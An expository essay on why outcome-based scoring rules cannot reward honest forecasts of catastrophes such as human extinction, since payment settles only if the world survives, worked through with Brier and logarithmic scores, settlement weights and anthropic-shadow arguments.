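# Why Catastrophes That Never Resolve Defeat Outcome-Based Incentives for Honest Risk Reports

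## How forecasters are paid to be honest

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's points or payment by comparing the probability they stated with what then happened. Meteorologists were the first to use scoring rules, around 1950. Economists later adopted them to find out what people believe, and online forecasting tournaments now use them to rank players. Someone has to check the outcome, which takes a day for a rain forecast. This can't work for human extinction, because anyone alive to check would find that it hasn't happened, and nobody would be left to check or pay the forecaster after it did.

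Suppose a regulator requires an AI company to state the probability that its next system will cause human extinction within ten years, and plans to pay or fine the company based on how accurate the forecast turns out to be. The company reports 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, that forecast will look accurate, but so would almost any other small number. If the system does cause extinction, no regulator will be left to fine the company.

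The regulator is invented, but people do publish such numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post and objects that no data support the figure. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a figure of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Survey organisers question many AI researchers at once, and developers describe how they see the danger in disclosures and safety cases. Panels of experienced forecasters also make estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed forecasting tournaments on threats to human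 survival.

### Honesty, accuracy and effort

Shendruk questions whether the number is well founded, but Hubinger may still have meant exactly what he wrote. A report is honest if the stated probability equals what the reporter believes, even if the belief is poorly grounded. Accuracy is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Effort is the work that goes into the estimate, and a forecaster can be honest without doing any.

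*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, describes two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who face a long run of similar events and honestly report how probable they think each one is. Alice's belief is correct and Babur's is not. Under a well-designed rule, Alice ends up with the better average score, but it takes a long run to separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. A rule can give forecasters a reason to be honest even on a single question, because Babur can work out before anything has happened that he should expect a worse score if he reports a number he does not believe. This is why scoring looks like a promising tool for extinction, where there will never be a long run.

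### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The idea came from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956.

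Most scoring in practice uses one of two strictly proper rules. In both, q is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score: (q − x)², where lower is better.

Logarithmic score: ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

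A reporter who believes an event has a 30% chance, but states a probability of q, expects a Brier score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q². Lower scores are better. The derivative with respect to q is 2q − 0.6, which is negative below q = 0.3, zero at 0.3 and positive above it, so her best report is 30%. The logarithmic score gives the same result. Its expected value is 0.3 ln q + 0.7 ln(1 − q), and the derivative, 0.3/q − 0.7/(1 − q), is also zero at q = 0.3.

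Some rules look just as sensible but fail to reward honesty. If the penalty is the absolute error, the distance between q and x, her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so she does best to report zero rather than 0.3.

| Report by someone who believes 30% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
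|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened also rewards her for misreporting her beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She expects to earn 0.54 (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) if she reports those beliefs, but 0.70 if she reports a 100% chance of sun.

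If forecasters were scored by absolute error, nearly everyone would report a zero chance of extinction, including people who privately believe the chance is 40%. A better formula, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, fixes this when forecasters can be paid whatever happens. But if only survivors can collect, reporting zero is the best strategy under those scores too, and this problem is much harder to solve.

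The choice between the two proper rules matters for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gave it 1 in 100,000, and it happened. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.99998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −11.5. A forecaster who had said zero would get the worst possible Brier score, 1, but could recover with good forecasts elsewhere. Her logarithmic score would be minus infinity, which no other forecasts could offset. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risk. But the severe penalty applies only if the event occurs, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

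Karger and colleagues also consider a more radical proposal from scholars who hold that underestimating an existential risk is far worse than overestimating it, and that the score should therefore penalize underestimates more heavily. Karger and colleagues would keep the scoring rule proper and leave the asymmetry to policymakers, who can decide to act on a small probability once they have an undistorted one. This seems right to me only in that it separates estimating a risk from deciding how to respond to it.

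 A skewed rule would buy exaggeration, and whoever read the forecasts would have to work out how much to subtract.

Getting an analyst to do research is harder than getting her to report honestly. In Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the client announces a scoring rule, the analyst decides whether to pay for research, she reports, the outcome becomes known, and the client pays her. A proper rule makes honest reporting her best choice, but she may still gain less from the research than it costs.

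When an event is rare, a forecaster gains little from learning more about it. If she believes its probability is p and reports that honestly, she expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Suppose the client pays her $100 minus $100 times her score, and a study would move her estimate from 50% to either 25% or 75%, with equal chances. Her expected score would fall from 0.25 to 0.1875, so the study is worth $6.25 to her. If the study would instead move her from 1% to either zero or 2%, again with equal chances, her expected score would fall only from 0.0099 to 0.0098, and the study is worth one cent. The client could multiply all payments by a million, which would make this second study worth $10,000 and the largest payout $100 million.

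Liu and Saona look for the payment rule that most strongly encourages research when payments have a ceiling. For a yes/no event, the best rule they construct has one set of terms for every report above the starting probability and another for every report below it. An analyst who starts at 1% and comes to believe 2% therefore expects the same payment whether she reports 2% or 40%. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and a regulator who wanted both hard work and an exact number would have to trade some of one for the other.

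### Four conditions

The calculation above assumes four things: someone observes the outcome, the payer can still pay, the payment is worth the same to the reporter in every outcome, and the reporter cares only about the score. The first two together make up settlement. A catastrophe can violate all four assumptions, though the last usually fails long before any catastrophe, while the company still has a product to sell.

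Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates that failure with a small-town mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a stake in what he forecasts, which an ordinary scoring rule doesn't account for. Boutilier proposes adding a payment that offsets whatever the expert gains or loses from the decision. The mayor has to know the size of that gain or loss. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit misreporting but not rule it out.

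An AI company's stake could be very large compared with any score. A company that believes the probability is p but states q raises its expected Brier score by exactly (q − p)², so a modest lie adds little. Suppose the regulator allows a launch only if the stated probability is 1% or lower, and fines the company some multiple of its Brier score. A company that believes 5% and says 1% adds 0.0016 to its expected score. If the launch is worth $1 billion, the multiple has to exceed $625 billion to make honesty more profitable, even assuming that the company could and would pay the fine in every outcome.

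Prizes cause a milder version of the same problem. Contest entrants want to beat the others, which is different from wanting a good score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that truth-telling cannot be strictly the best strategy in a contest unless chance plays some part in picking the winner.

The condition on how forecasters value money fails even for ordinary events, because most people dislike risk. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Her client pays her 100[1 − (q − x)²], where q is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting 75% earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns her 75 either way. If she is cautious enough, she reports 50% to get the certain 75.

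The client can correct for the expert's caution by adjusting the payments, if he knows how cautious she is. Or he can offer her chances of winning one fixed prize, so that she has only winning and losing to compare. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) finds that such lotteries recover the expert's true belief as long as she has no other stake in whether the event happens, which the paper calls the no-stakes condition. Extinction severely violates this condition, because the lottery needs a prize she values equally whether or not the event happens, and a prize is worthless to her if she is dead.

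The last requirement is settlement. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a forecast need only have a chance of being scored. A journal could ask experts which of ten studies would replicate, rerun one at random, and still give every expert a reason to be honest about all ten. A one-in-ten chance of scoring multiplies the expected score of every possible report by a tenth, so the best report stays the same. But the chance of scoring must not depend on the outcome. If the journal reran only the studies that were going to fail, the experts would learn to predict failure.

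*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of scoring forecasts only when the outcome is extreme. It simulated 10,000 cases and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The public tends to judge forecasters this way, paying attention to forecasts after a crash or an earthquake, so constantly predicting disaster is good for a forecaster's career.

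Extinction selects in the opposite direction, because forecasts can be settled only if the disaster doesn't happen. Lehmann gives a business example in which a manager asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her at the end of that quarter. If the firm fails, she gets nothing whatever she said, so she has an incentive to give the report that would pay her the most if the firm survives.

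## Why payment only in surviving worlds rewards a report of zero

The adviser in Lehmann's example should therefore tell the manager that the risk of bankruptcy is zero, even if she thinks the firm will probably fail. Lehmann expects the same problem when a policymaker asks experts how likely a pandemic is to cause a global catastrophe and promises to reward accurate answers afterwards. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

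1. The reporter receives her payment after the outcome, and the amount depends on how close her probability came to what happened.
2. If the catastrophe happens, the payment is worth nothing to her.
3. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the payment keeps its full value.
4. When an event doesn't happen, the best score goes to whoever gave it a probability of zero.
5. The reporter picks the number with the highest expected payment.

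A forecaster who is paid only if the world survives reports zero whether she believes the risk is 1% or 60%, so the policymaker can't tell from her report which she believes. The exception is a forecaster who is certain of the catastrophe. She expects no payment whatever she reports, so she expects to lose nothing by being honest.

No choice of formula avoids premise 4. Under a strictly proper rule, someone who is certain that an event won't happen does best by reporting zero, since that is the probability she believes. A reporter who is paid only if the event doesn't happen also does best by reporting zero, because she considers only that outcome when working out her payment.

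The payer chooses whether premise 1 holds, and most proposed remedies start by dropping it. For instance, the payer can pay before the outcome or score the reporter against something other than the catastrophe. If the payer keeps premise 1, the argument depends on how much value the payment loses in a disaster and on whether the payment motivates reporters at all.

### When the payment loses only part of its value

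Many disasters would leave the payment worth something. Let w1 be the settlement weight if the catastrophe happens, meaning how much the promised payment would then be worth to the reporter, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (full value). Let w0 be the settlement weight if it doesn't happen. She believes the probability is p and reports q. The payer gives her a fixed fee and deducts a multiple of her Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if the catastrophe happens and q² if it doesn't. Nothing she writes changes the fee, so she picks the q that makes the expected value of the deductions as small as possible:

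p·w1·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·w0·q²

The derivative with respect to q is −2p·w1·(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)·w0·q. Setting it to zero and solving for q gives her best report:

q = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1 − p))

Suppose she believes the probability of catastrophe is 10% and w0 is 1. If w1 is also 1, her best report is 10%. Her best report falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, if w1 is 0.1, and to zero if w1 is 0.

| Settlement weight if the catastrophe happens (w0 = 1) | Best report if she believes 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
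|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.99% | 8.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula multiplies the reporter's odds by w1/w0. If that ratio is one tenth, a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 90. Only the ratio matters, so a payment that loses half its value in every outcome does not distort the report.

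As long as w1 is above zero, a regulator who knows it can recover the reporter's belief from her report. If w1 is 0.1 and she reports 1.1%, he multiplies the odds by ten and gets her actual belief of 10%. But he has to know the weight quite well. If he assumes 0.1 when she is using 0.01, she reports 0.11% and he concludes that she believes 1.1%. If the weight is exactly zero, he can't recover her belief, because every belief short of certainty produces a report of zero.

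The logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule lead to the same formula. A reporter who believes 10% and expects a tenth of the value after a disaster ranks her possible reports in the same order as someone who believes 1.1% and expects full value either way. Under a strictly proper rule, the second person's best report is 1.1%, so the first person's is too. Gneiting and Ranjan proved the general result in 2011 for forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall. As Lerch and colleagues present it, multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper, and the forecaster does best by multiplying her honest forecast by that weight and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to one. For yes/no events, *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) traces the result to a lemma that Dennis Lindley published in 1982.

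Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, credit Holzmann and Klar with a repair. Here, the payer would run the reporter's number through the formula before scoring it. If she says 10%, he scores 1.1%, so she no longer gains by making the adjustment herself. This works for any known w1 above zero. If w1 is zero, the formula turns every report into zero, so every report earns the same payment and she has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

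Research also becomes worthless to the reporter when w1 is zero. A study might move her estimate from 10% to 40%, but her best report would still be zero, so she wouldn't pay for the study.

### No payer, no payee, worthless money

A payment can lose its value in three ways. The payer can disappear, as in Lehmann's bankruptcy example, where the firm fails but the adviser survives and her currency keeps its value. The adviser can die while the firm prospers. Or both can survive while the currency loses its value. An Australian reader commenting on the LessWrong post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* worried about this last problem when betting on nuclear war. The reader expected Australia's government to keep functioning better than most, but the bets would pay in US dollars.

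Investors already put a price on that last problem. They can buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on the same eurozone government in either euros or dollars. Augustin, Chernov and Song (2018), in *Sovereign credit risk and exchange rates*, use the gap between the two prices to estimate how far markets expect the euro to fall if the government defaults. Someone who insures against a eurozone default in euros may therefore receive a payment that has lost value just when she needs it.

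The settlement weight is roughly the chance that a payer still exists and pays, times the chance that the reporter is alive, times the value of the money relative to normal times. If a disaster kills 10% of people at random and leaves governments and currencies intact, the weight is 0.9, and a reporter who puts the disaster's probability at 10% does best to report 9.1%, which is only a slight distortion. If only half of all payers honor their contracts afterwards, the weight falls to 0.45 and her best report to 4.8%. If prices have also doubled, her best report falls to 2.4%. These inputs are invented, but the example suggests that damage to institutions can matter more than the deaths.

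If civilization collapses, the reporter may well be alive, but she would struggle to collect her payment. If she has a one in a hundred chance of collecting something worth having, her best report is 0.11%. For human extinction, her best report is exactly zero because she has no chance of collecting.

The essay *futarchy xrisks and near misses* objects that too many people jump to that last case. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets guide government policy, and the usual complaint about markets in existential risk is that people can't collect on their bets if they are dead. The essay replies that many such disasters would be survivable or would take a while to kill everyone, as when a nuclear winter sets off one failure after another. Markets would probably, but not certainly, collapse. It also mentions Hanson's suggestion of trading tickets to refuges, which people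 would want most when disaster looked likely. This is a fair objection to treating w1 as zero for every catastrophe, but it helps less than it seems to, because a weight of 0.01 still turns a belief of 50% into a report of about 1%.

Each kind of loss also has an ordinary remedy. The manager could deposit the adviser's bonus with a bank that will outlive the firm. A contract can name the reporter's children as heirs, or promise grain instead of dollars. Grain might be worth more to her in a famine than in a normal year, in which case she would give less weight to payment in the normal year and her best report would be too high. None of these remedies works for extinction, because no bank or heirs would remain.

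### Checking some forecasts and not others

Honest extinction forecasts would be easier to reward if the only problem were that outcomes are hard to observe. The probability that an outcome is checked acts like a settlement weight. For the journal that reruns one study in ten at random, the weight is 0.1 whether or not the study replicates, so the ratio of the two weights is 1 and an honest report still earns the highest expected payment.

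Suppose an auditor checks 90% of forecasts after quiet years but only 30% after disasters, because disasters destroy records. The ratio of the disaster rate to the quiet-year rate is one third, and a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% should report 3.6%. The auditor gets worse reports than the journal does, even though it checks far more forecasts.

Payers don't have to select at random, as long as they select on something they know beforehand and the forecaster can't influence. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes an imaginary weather agency that has a cheap automated system for forecasting hourly rain and a more expensive one, whose staff insist that it does better in heavy rain. The agency decides to compare the two systems' squared errors on heavy rain only, and to close the expensive system if its error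 isn't lower.

Suppose the agency checks only the hours in which at least 20 mm fell. The staff should then forecast, for every hour, the amount they would expect if they already knew that 20 mm had fallen, even when they think it will stay dry. Or suppose it checks the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm. The staff see the automated forecast before they issue their own, so when they expect it to do badly they can raise theirs to 20 mm and force a comparison. They have no way to cheat if the agency checks only the hours for which the automated system forecast at least 20 mm. (Its developers do, though. They can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.)

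A regulator could therefore score only the forecasts about an AI company's largest models, or only those from randomly chosen companies, without weakening the incentive for honesty, as long as the companies can't affect the selection. Scoring forecasts only if humanity survives does weaken that incentive, because survival is the outcome the regulator asked about.

The selection can also affect questions that aren't about extinction. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die comes up 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost 50 cents. But if a roll of 1 cancels all bets and returns everyone's money, buyers lose only on a 2 or a 3, and the contract is worth 60 cents. Extinction corresponds to the roll of 1. An event that makes extinction less likely will look overpriced in a betting market, because bets on it are more likely to settle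 if it happens.

The effect is tiny so far. The post uses the example of a 2025 contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would have disrupted the supply of AI chips. It assumes a 3% chance of extinction that year, falling to 0.2% if China invaded, which raises the value of a 9-cent contract to 9.27 cents.

### Checking only after disasters

When the public looks up forecasts only after a crash, w1 is 1 and w0 is close to zero. A forecaster who believes 10%, and who expects a tenth as much attention if nothing happens, does best to report 53%. If people will look at her forecast only after a disaster, she does best to report 100% for anything she considers possible.

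Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and their extremist benefits from it even when forecasters state a full range of probabilities instead of a single number. Lerch and colleagues scored the extremist and the ideal forecaster with the logarithmic rule, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster averaged 1.22 and the extremist 5.90. Over the top 5% alone, the extremist did better, averaging 1.88 to the ideal forecaster's 2.30. The dilemma fades when outcomes are easy to predict, because then the ideal forecaster does well on extreme days too.

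Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes how this affects forecasters' careers. An economist who predicts a financial crisis every year goes unnoticed while the economy does well, then gets television interviews and sells books when a crisis comes. Forecasters who give no warning can be blamed if a disaster occurs, as when Italian prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

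One good remedy for the forecaster's dilemma is a score that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes but also counts ordinary days. On an ordinary day, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to an extreme outcome, and it penalizes her if that probability was high. Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to the same simulated cases, and the ideal forecaster beat the extremist, 0.164 to 2.205. This correction is possible because the ordinary days are on record and had merely been neglected. A regulator who wanted the same correction for extinction forecasts would have to include the cases in which humanity died out.

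Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave, never by what happened. For example, one would check whether the event followed on about a tenth of the occasions when she said 10%. He illustrates the danger of grouping by outcome with a supermarket that looks back at everything it failed to sell on a given day. Each item had a sales forecast above zero, so every forecast looks too high, even if the forecaster did her job perfectly. Similarly, when people look back on a year that humanity survived, every forecast of extinction above zero looks too high, including the correct ones. Even if they grouped the forecasts by stated probability, they would find no extinctions in any group.

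### Bigger prizes and fines

A regulator can't fix weak incentives by doubling the payment in every outcome, because the ratio of the weights doesn't change, so the best report stays the same. When only survivors collect, larger payments make the problem worse.

Suppose the regulator pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. If humanity survives, a reporter who honestly said 10% gets $99, and one who honestly said 40% gets $84. Both would have received $100 for saying zero, so honesty costs the first reporter $1, which she may not mind, and the second $16. If the regulator raises the maximum payment to $1 million, honesty costs them $10,000 and $160,000.

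Fines have the same defect. Suppose the company that believes the risk is 5% has to report 1% to launch its product, and the regulator fines it $625 billion times its Brier score, the level at which honesty starts to pay under ordinary settlement. If the regulator can collect only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, the company pays about $1.56 billion for reporting 5% and about $0.06 billion for reporting 1%. Lying therefore saves it $1.5 billion in fines, on top of the $1 billion it gains from the launch.

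He could instead raise the payment only in the outcome where it loses value. If w1 is 0.1, paying ten times as much after the disaster offsets the loss. Hoga and Lehmann consider a similar correction for forecasters who prefer earlier rewards, and point out that the payer has to know how impatient each forecaster is. For a catastrophe, the payer also has to keep ten times as much money safe through it. If w1 is zero, no increase in the payment can make up for the lost value.

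Reputation has the same problem, because people can't respect an expert for being right until they have seen the outcome. An expert who gave extinction a 40% chance will look foolish to more people with every year that passes, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to give her credit. She can earn respect beforehand for the care she took, but that respect doesn't depend on whether she was right.

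### Reporters who care about the truth

Premise 5 is the least believable as a description of people. Many experts would give up a dollar to report what they believe, and some would give up $10,000. The argument allows for some reports above zero, but it implies that the payment gives experts no reason to be honest, so any honesty must come from other motives.

Hoga and Lehmann have evidence on how far forecasters distort their reports when the timing of rewards gives them a slight incentive to misreport. If a player leads a best-of-three series 1–0 and each match is a coin toss, the honest probability that she wins the series is 75%. But she can win the series in the next match and can't lose it until the one after, so a forecaster who bets on her may be paid sooner. If the forecaster values a reward after the next match 10% more than the same reward one match later, the forecaster's best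 report is 76.2%.

The forecasting site Metaculus often creates this situation because it awards points soon after an answer becomes known. Some of its questions, such as which party will control the US Senate after an election, settle on a scheduled date. Others, such as whether Emmanuel Macron will dissolve the French National Assembly before his term ends, can settle at any moment. On these, people who predict that the event will happen can earn points early, while people who predict that it won't have to wait for the deadline.

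Hoga and Lehmann compared 202 active users' forecasts for 775 scheduled events and 798 events that could happen early. They estimated that when the true chance was 30%, forecasts averaged 32.9% for scheduled events and 36.4% for events that could happen early. When the true chance was 70%, the averages were about 70% and 79%. The gap remained when they compared each user's forecasts only with that user's own and balanced the two sets of questions by topic.

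They conclude that forecasters respond to the incentive, and suspect that the incentive is much stronger than the response, because people also want to be honest and to look honest. There is some reason to doubt that conclusion. Half of the forecasts looked ahead less than four months, and the gap at 70% corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.6. Impatience alone would produce that gap only if forecasters valued points today about 60% more than points a few months later. They may instead overestimate how quickly things change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts run too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, as their theory predicts. That rules out a habit of giving high numbers to everything, but people who expect too much change would make the same mistake. So the Metaculus data are consistent with premise 5 but don't establish it.

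Hoga and Lehmann's preferred fix is to wait until a fixed date and reward everyone then, whichever way the question resolved. This would work for the National Assembly question but not for extinction, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to reward.

### Accuracy that nobody has to pay for

Some people want accurate beliefs for their own sake, whether or not anyone checks. Death might distort that wish as it distorts payments, since a dead person has no beliefs to be accurate. In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, the philosopher Pruss (2026) studies a version of this question. He uses a proper score to measure how good it is for a person to have the beliefs she has at a given moment, with higher scores for beliefs closer to the truth, and adds up these scores over her lifetime. He proved that if the length of her life is fixed, she expects the best lifetime score from the beliefs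 she actually holds. He suspected that the result might fail when the time of death is random.

The same day, Pruss (2026), in *Epistemic utilities and death*, proved that it survives. Suppose a person might die before the next moment. If she dies, that moment adds zero to her total, whatever she believed. If she lives, she notices that she is alive, revises her beliefs to fit, and the revised beliefs receive a score. Given that she is alive, a proper score favors her own revised beliefs over any others. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by her chance of survival can't reverse it, so her own beliefs still come out at least as good as any alternative. (The proof assumes that living people can tell they're alive, which Pruss admits is false when they're asleep.)

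In Pruss's case, the score for the next moment counts only if the person survives, yet she has no incentive to shade her beliefs toward zero. This is consistent with the argument here because Pruss scores her revised beliefs, while the regulator scores the number she wrote down beforehand. If two people face a possible extinction tonight, one might give it a 10% probability and the other zero. If they wake up tomorrow, both will know that it didn't happen, so Pruss gives them the same perfect score on that question. The regulator scores yesterday's reports and penalizes the person who said 10%.

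So on Pruss's account, tomorrow's score neither punishes nor rewards the worried person. Her reason to hold an accurate belief about tonight comes entirely from today's score. If she estimates the chance at 10%, she expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.09 from believing 10% and 0.10 from believing zero. Today's score counts in full even if she dies tonight, because her belief was already close to the truth or far from it while she held it, whether or not anyone observes the outcome. A regulator's payment, by contrast, depends on someone observing the outcome and on the reporter being there to collect it.

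## What can be learned from a catastrophe that has not happened

If settlement worked, and a regulator could pay every reporter in full whether or not the catastrophe happened, reporting zero would no longer be the best strategy. But the regulator would still struggle to tell an honest report of a small risk from a dishonest one, because both would lead him to expect many years without a catastrophe.

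### Ten quiet years

One AI company reports a hazard of 1% a year, meaning a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year that begins without one. A second company, with similar systems, reports 0.1%. If the first company is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If the second is right, it is 99.0%. Ten such years therefore favor the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.1, and a regulator who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of 52%.

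Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the factor by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so the factor takes about 330 years to reach 20. A single catastrophe would favor the higher figure by a factor of ten, which cancels the evidence from about 250 years without one.

Drug regulators have a rule of thumb that if none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If we apply the rule to years instead of patients, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. The rule is less accurate for small numbers, but an exact calculation shows that ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk as high as 26%.

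AI developers face the same problem when they pay testers to provoke harmful outputs from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses, that a new model produces harm half as often as the old one and that it hasn't improved. If the harm is rare enough, a test with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence either way, while one harmful output roughly doubles the odds that the model hasn't improved. Testers can run more prompts to make a clean result informative about rarer harms, but a regulator waiting to see whether civilization survives gets only one result a year.

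Even this slight evidence can mislead him if people acted on the report. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cite Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that confirmed US coronavirus infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read it as a warning of what would happen if people did nothing, so a lower count would not have shown that Fauci was wrong. Similarly, if the first company's 1% leads the regulator to impose strict controls and ten quiet years follow, the controls may be why those years were quiet.

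### What honesty about a small risk is worth

A reporter who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% adds (0.009)², or 0.000081, to her expected Brier score. If the regulator pays her $1 million minus $1 million times the score, the lie lowers her expected payment by $81.

Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score partly for this reason. They add that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. A rule that hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1% gives forecasters little reason to correct these errors. The table compares the two rules for a reporter who believes 1%, with the logarithmic score paying $1 million a point.

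| Effect of saying 0.1% instead of 1% | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| If the catastrophe doesn't happen | gains $99 | gains $9,050 |
| If the catastrophe happens | loses $17,901 | loses $2.3 million |
| On average, if the regulator pays in both cases | loses $81 | loses $14,067 |
| On average, if he pays only when it doesn't happen | gains $98 | gains $8,959 |

The dollar amounts in the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the logarithmic score has no worst value and the regulator has to pick a scale. But the logarithmic rule rewards honesty more strongly when settlement works. The average loss from lying under the logarithmic rule is about 1.6 times what the liar gains in a quiet year, compared with 0.8 times under the Brier score.

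For extinction, the advantage has no practical value. The honest reporter gains 2.3 points only in the world where nobody is left to pay her, while the under-reporter gains 0.009 points in every world that survives. The logarithmic rule also penalizes honesty more than the Brier score does in a year without a catastrophe, since a forecaster who says 1% instead of zero loses 0.01 points rather than 0.0001. Karger and colleagues' recommendation makes sense for rare disasters that leave both payer and forecaster in place, such as a pandemic that kills one person in a thousand.

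### Why every survivor sees a clean record

If a thousand inhabited planets each had an extinction hazard of 1% a year and another thousand each had a hazard of 0.1%, about 366 of the dangerous planets and 905 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after a century. All of those inhabitants would look back on a century without an extinction, including those who were lucky to survive.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper on events that could destroy the Earth or the observable universe, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that our survival so far doesn't show that such events are rare, because any observer will find that her own species has survived. They looked for a limit on the danger that doesn't depend on our survival, using the times at which habitable planets form.

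Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the resulting error. They suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that humanity survives. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 5 of 55 histories, or 9%, which underestimates the true chance by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as eruptions become more lethal. The paper concludes that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

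Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the calculation answers the wrong question. It starts from a known 50% chance and works out what survivors would see, whereas survivors know what they see and have to work out the chance. Suppose they find k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal. If the chance of an eruption is P and the chance of surviving one is Q, the probability of that record is

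[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] · Pᵏ · (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · Qᵏ

The last term doesn't contain P, so the value of P that makes the record most probable is k/n, as in estimating the bias of a coin. Survival makes the past look calmer than expected given P, but it is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She can learn from the Earth's survival, and Thomas sees no reason why an Earthling with the same information should learn less. His opponents could reply that whether the disaster happens affects how many people ever exist, and therefore how probable anyone should find her own existence. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on a theory of what people ought to believe before they know who they are.

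Thomas seems to me to have the better argument, as the example of the two thousand planets shows. Every survivor's record is clean, but 905 of the 1,271 surviving planets are the safer kind, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives on should think the safer kind about 2.5 times as likely as the riskier kind. A hundred quiet years give the same factor in the regulator's calculation.

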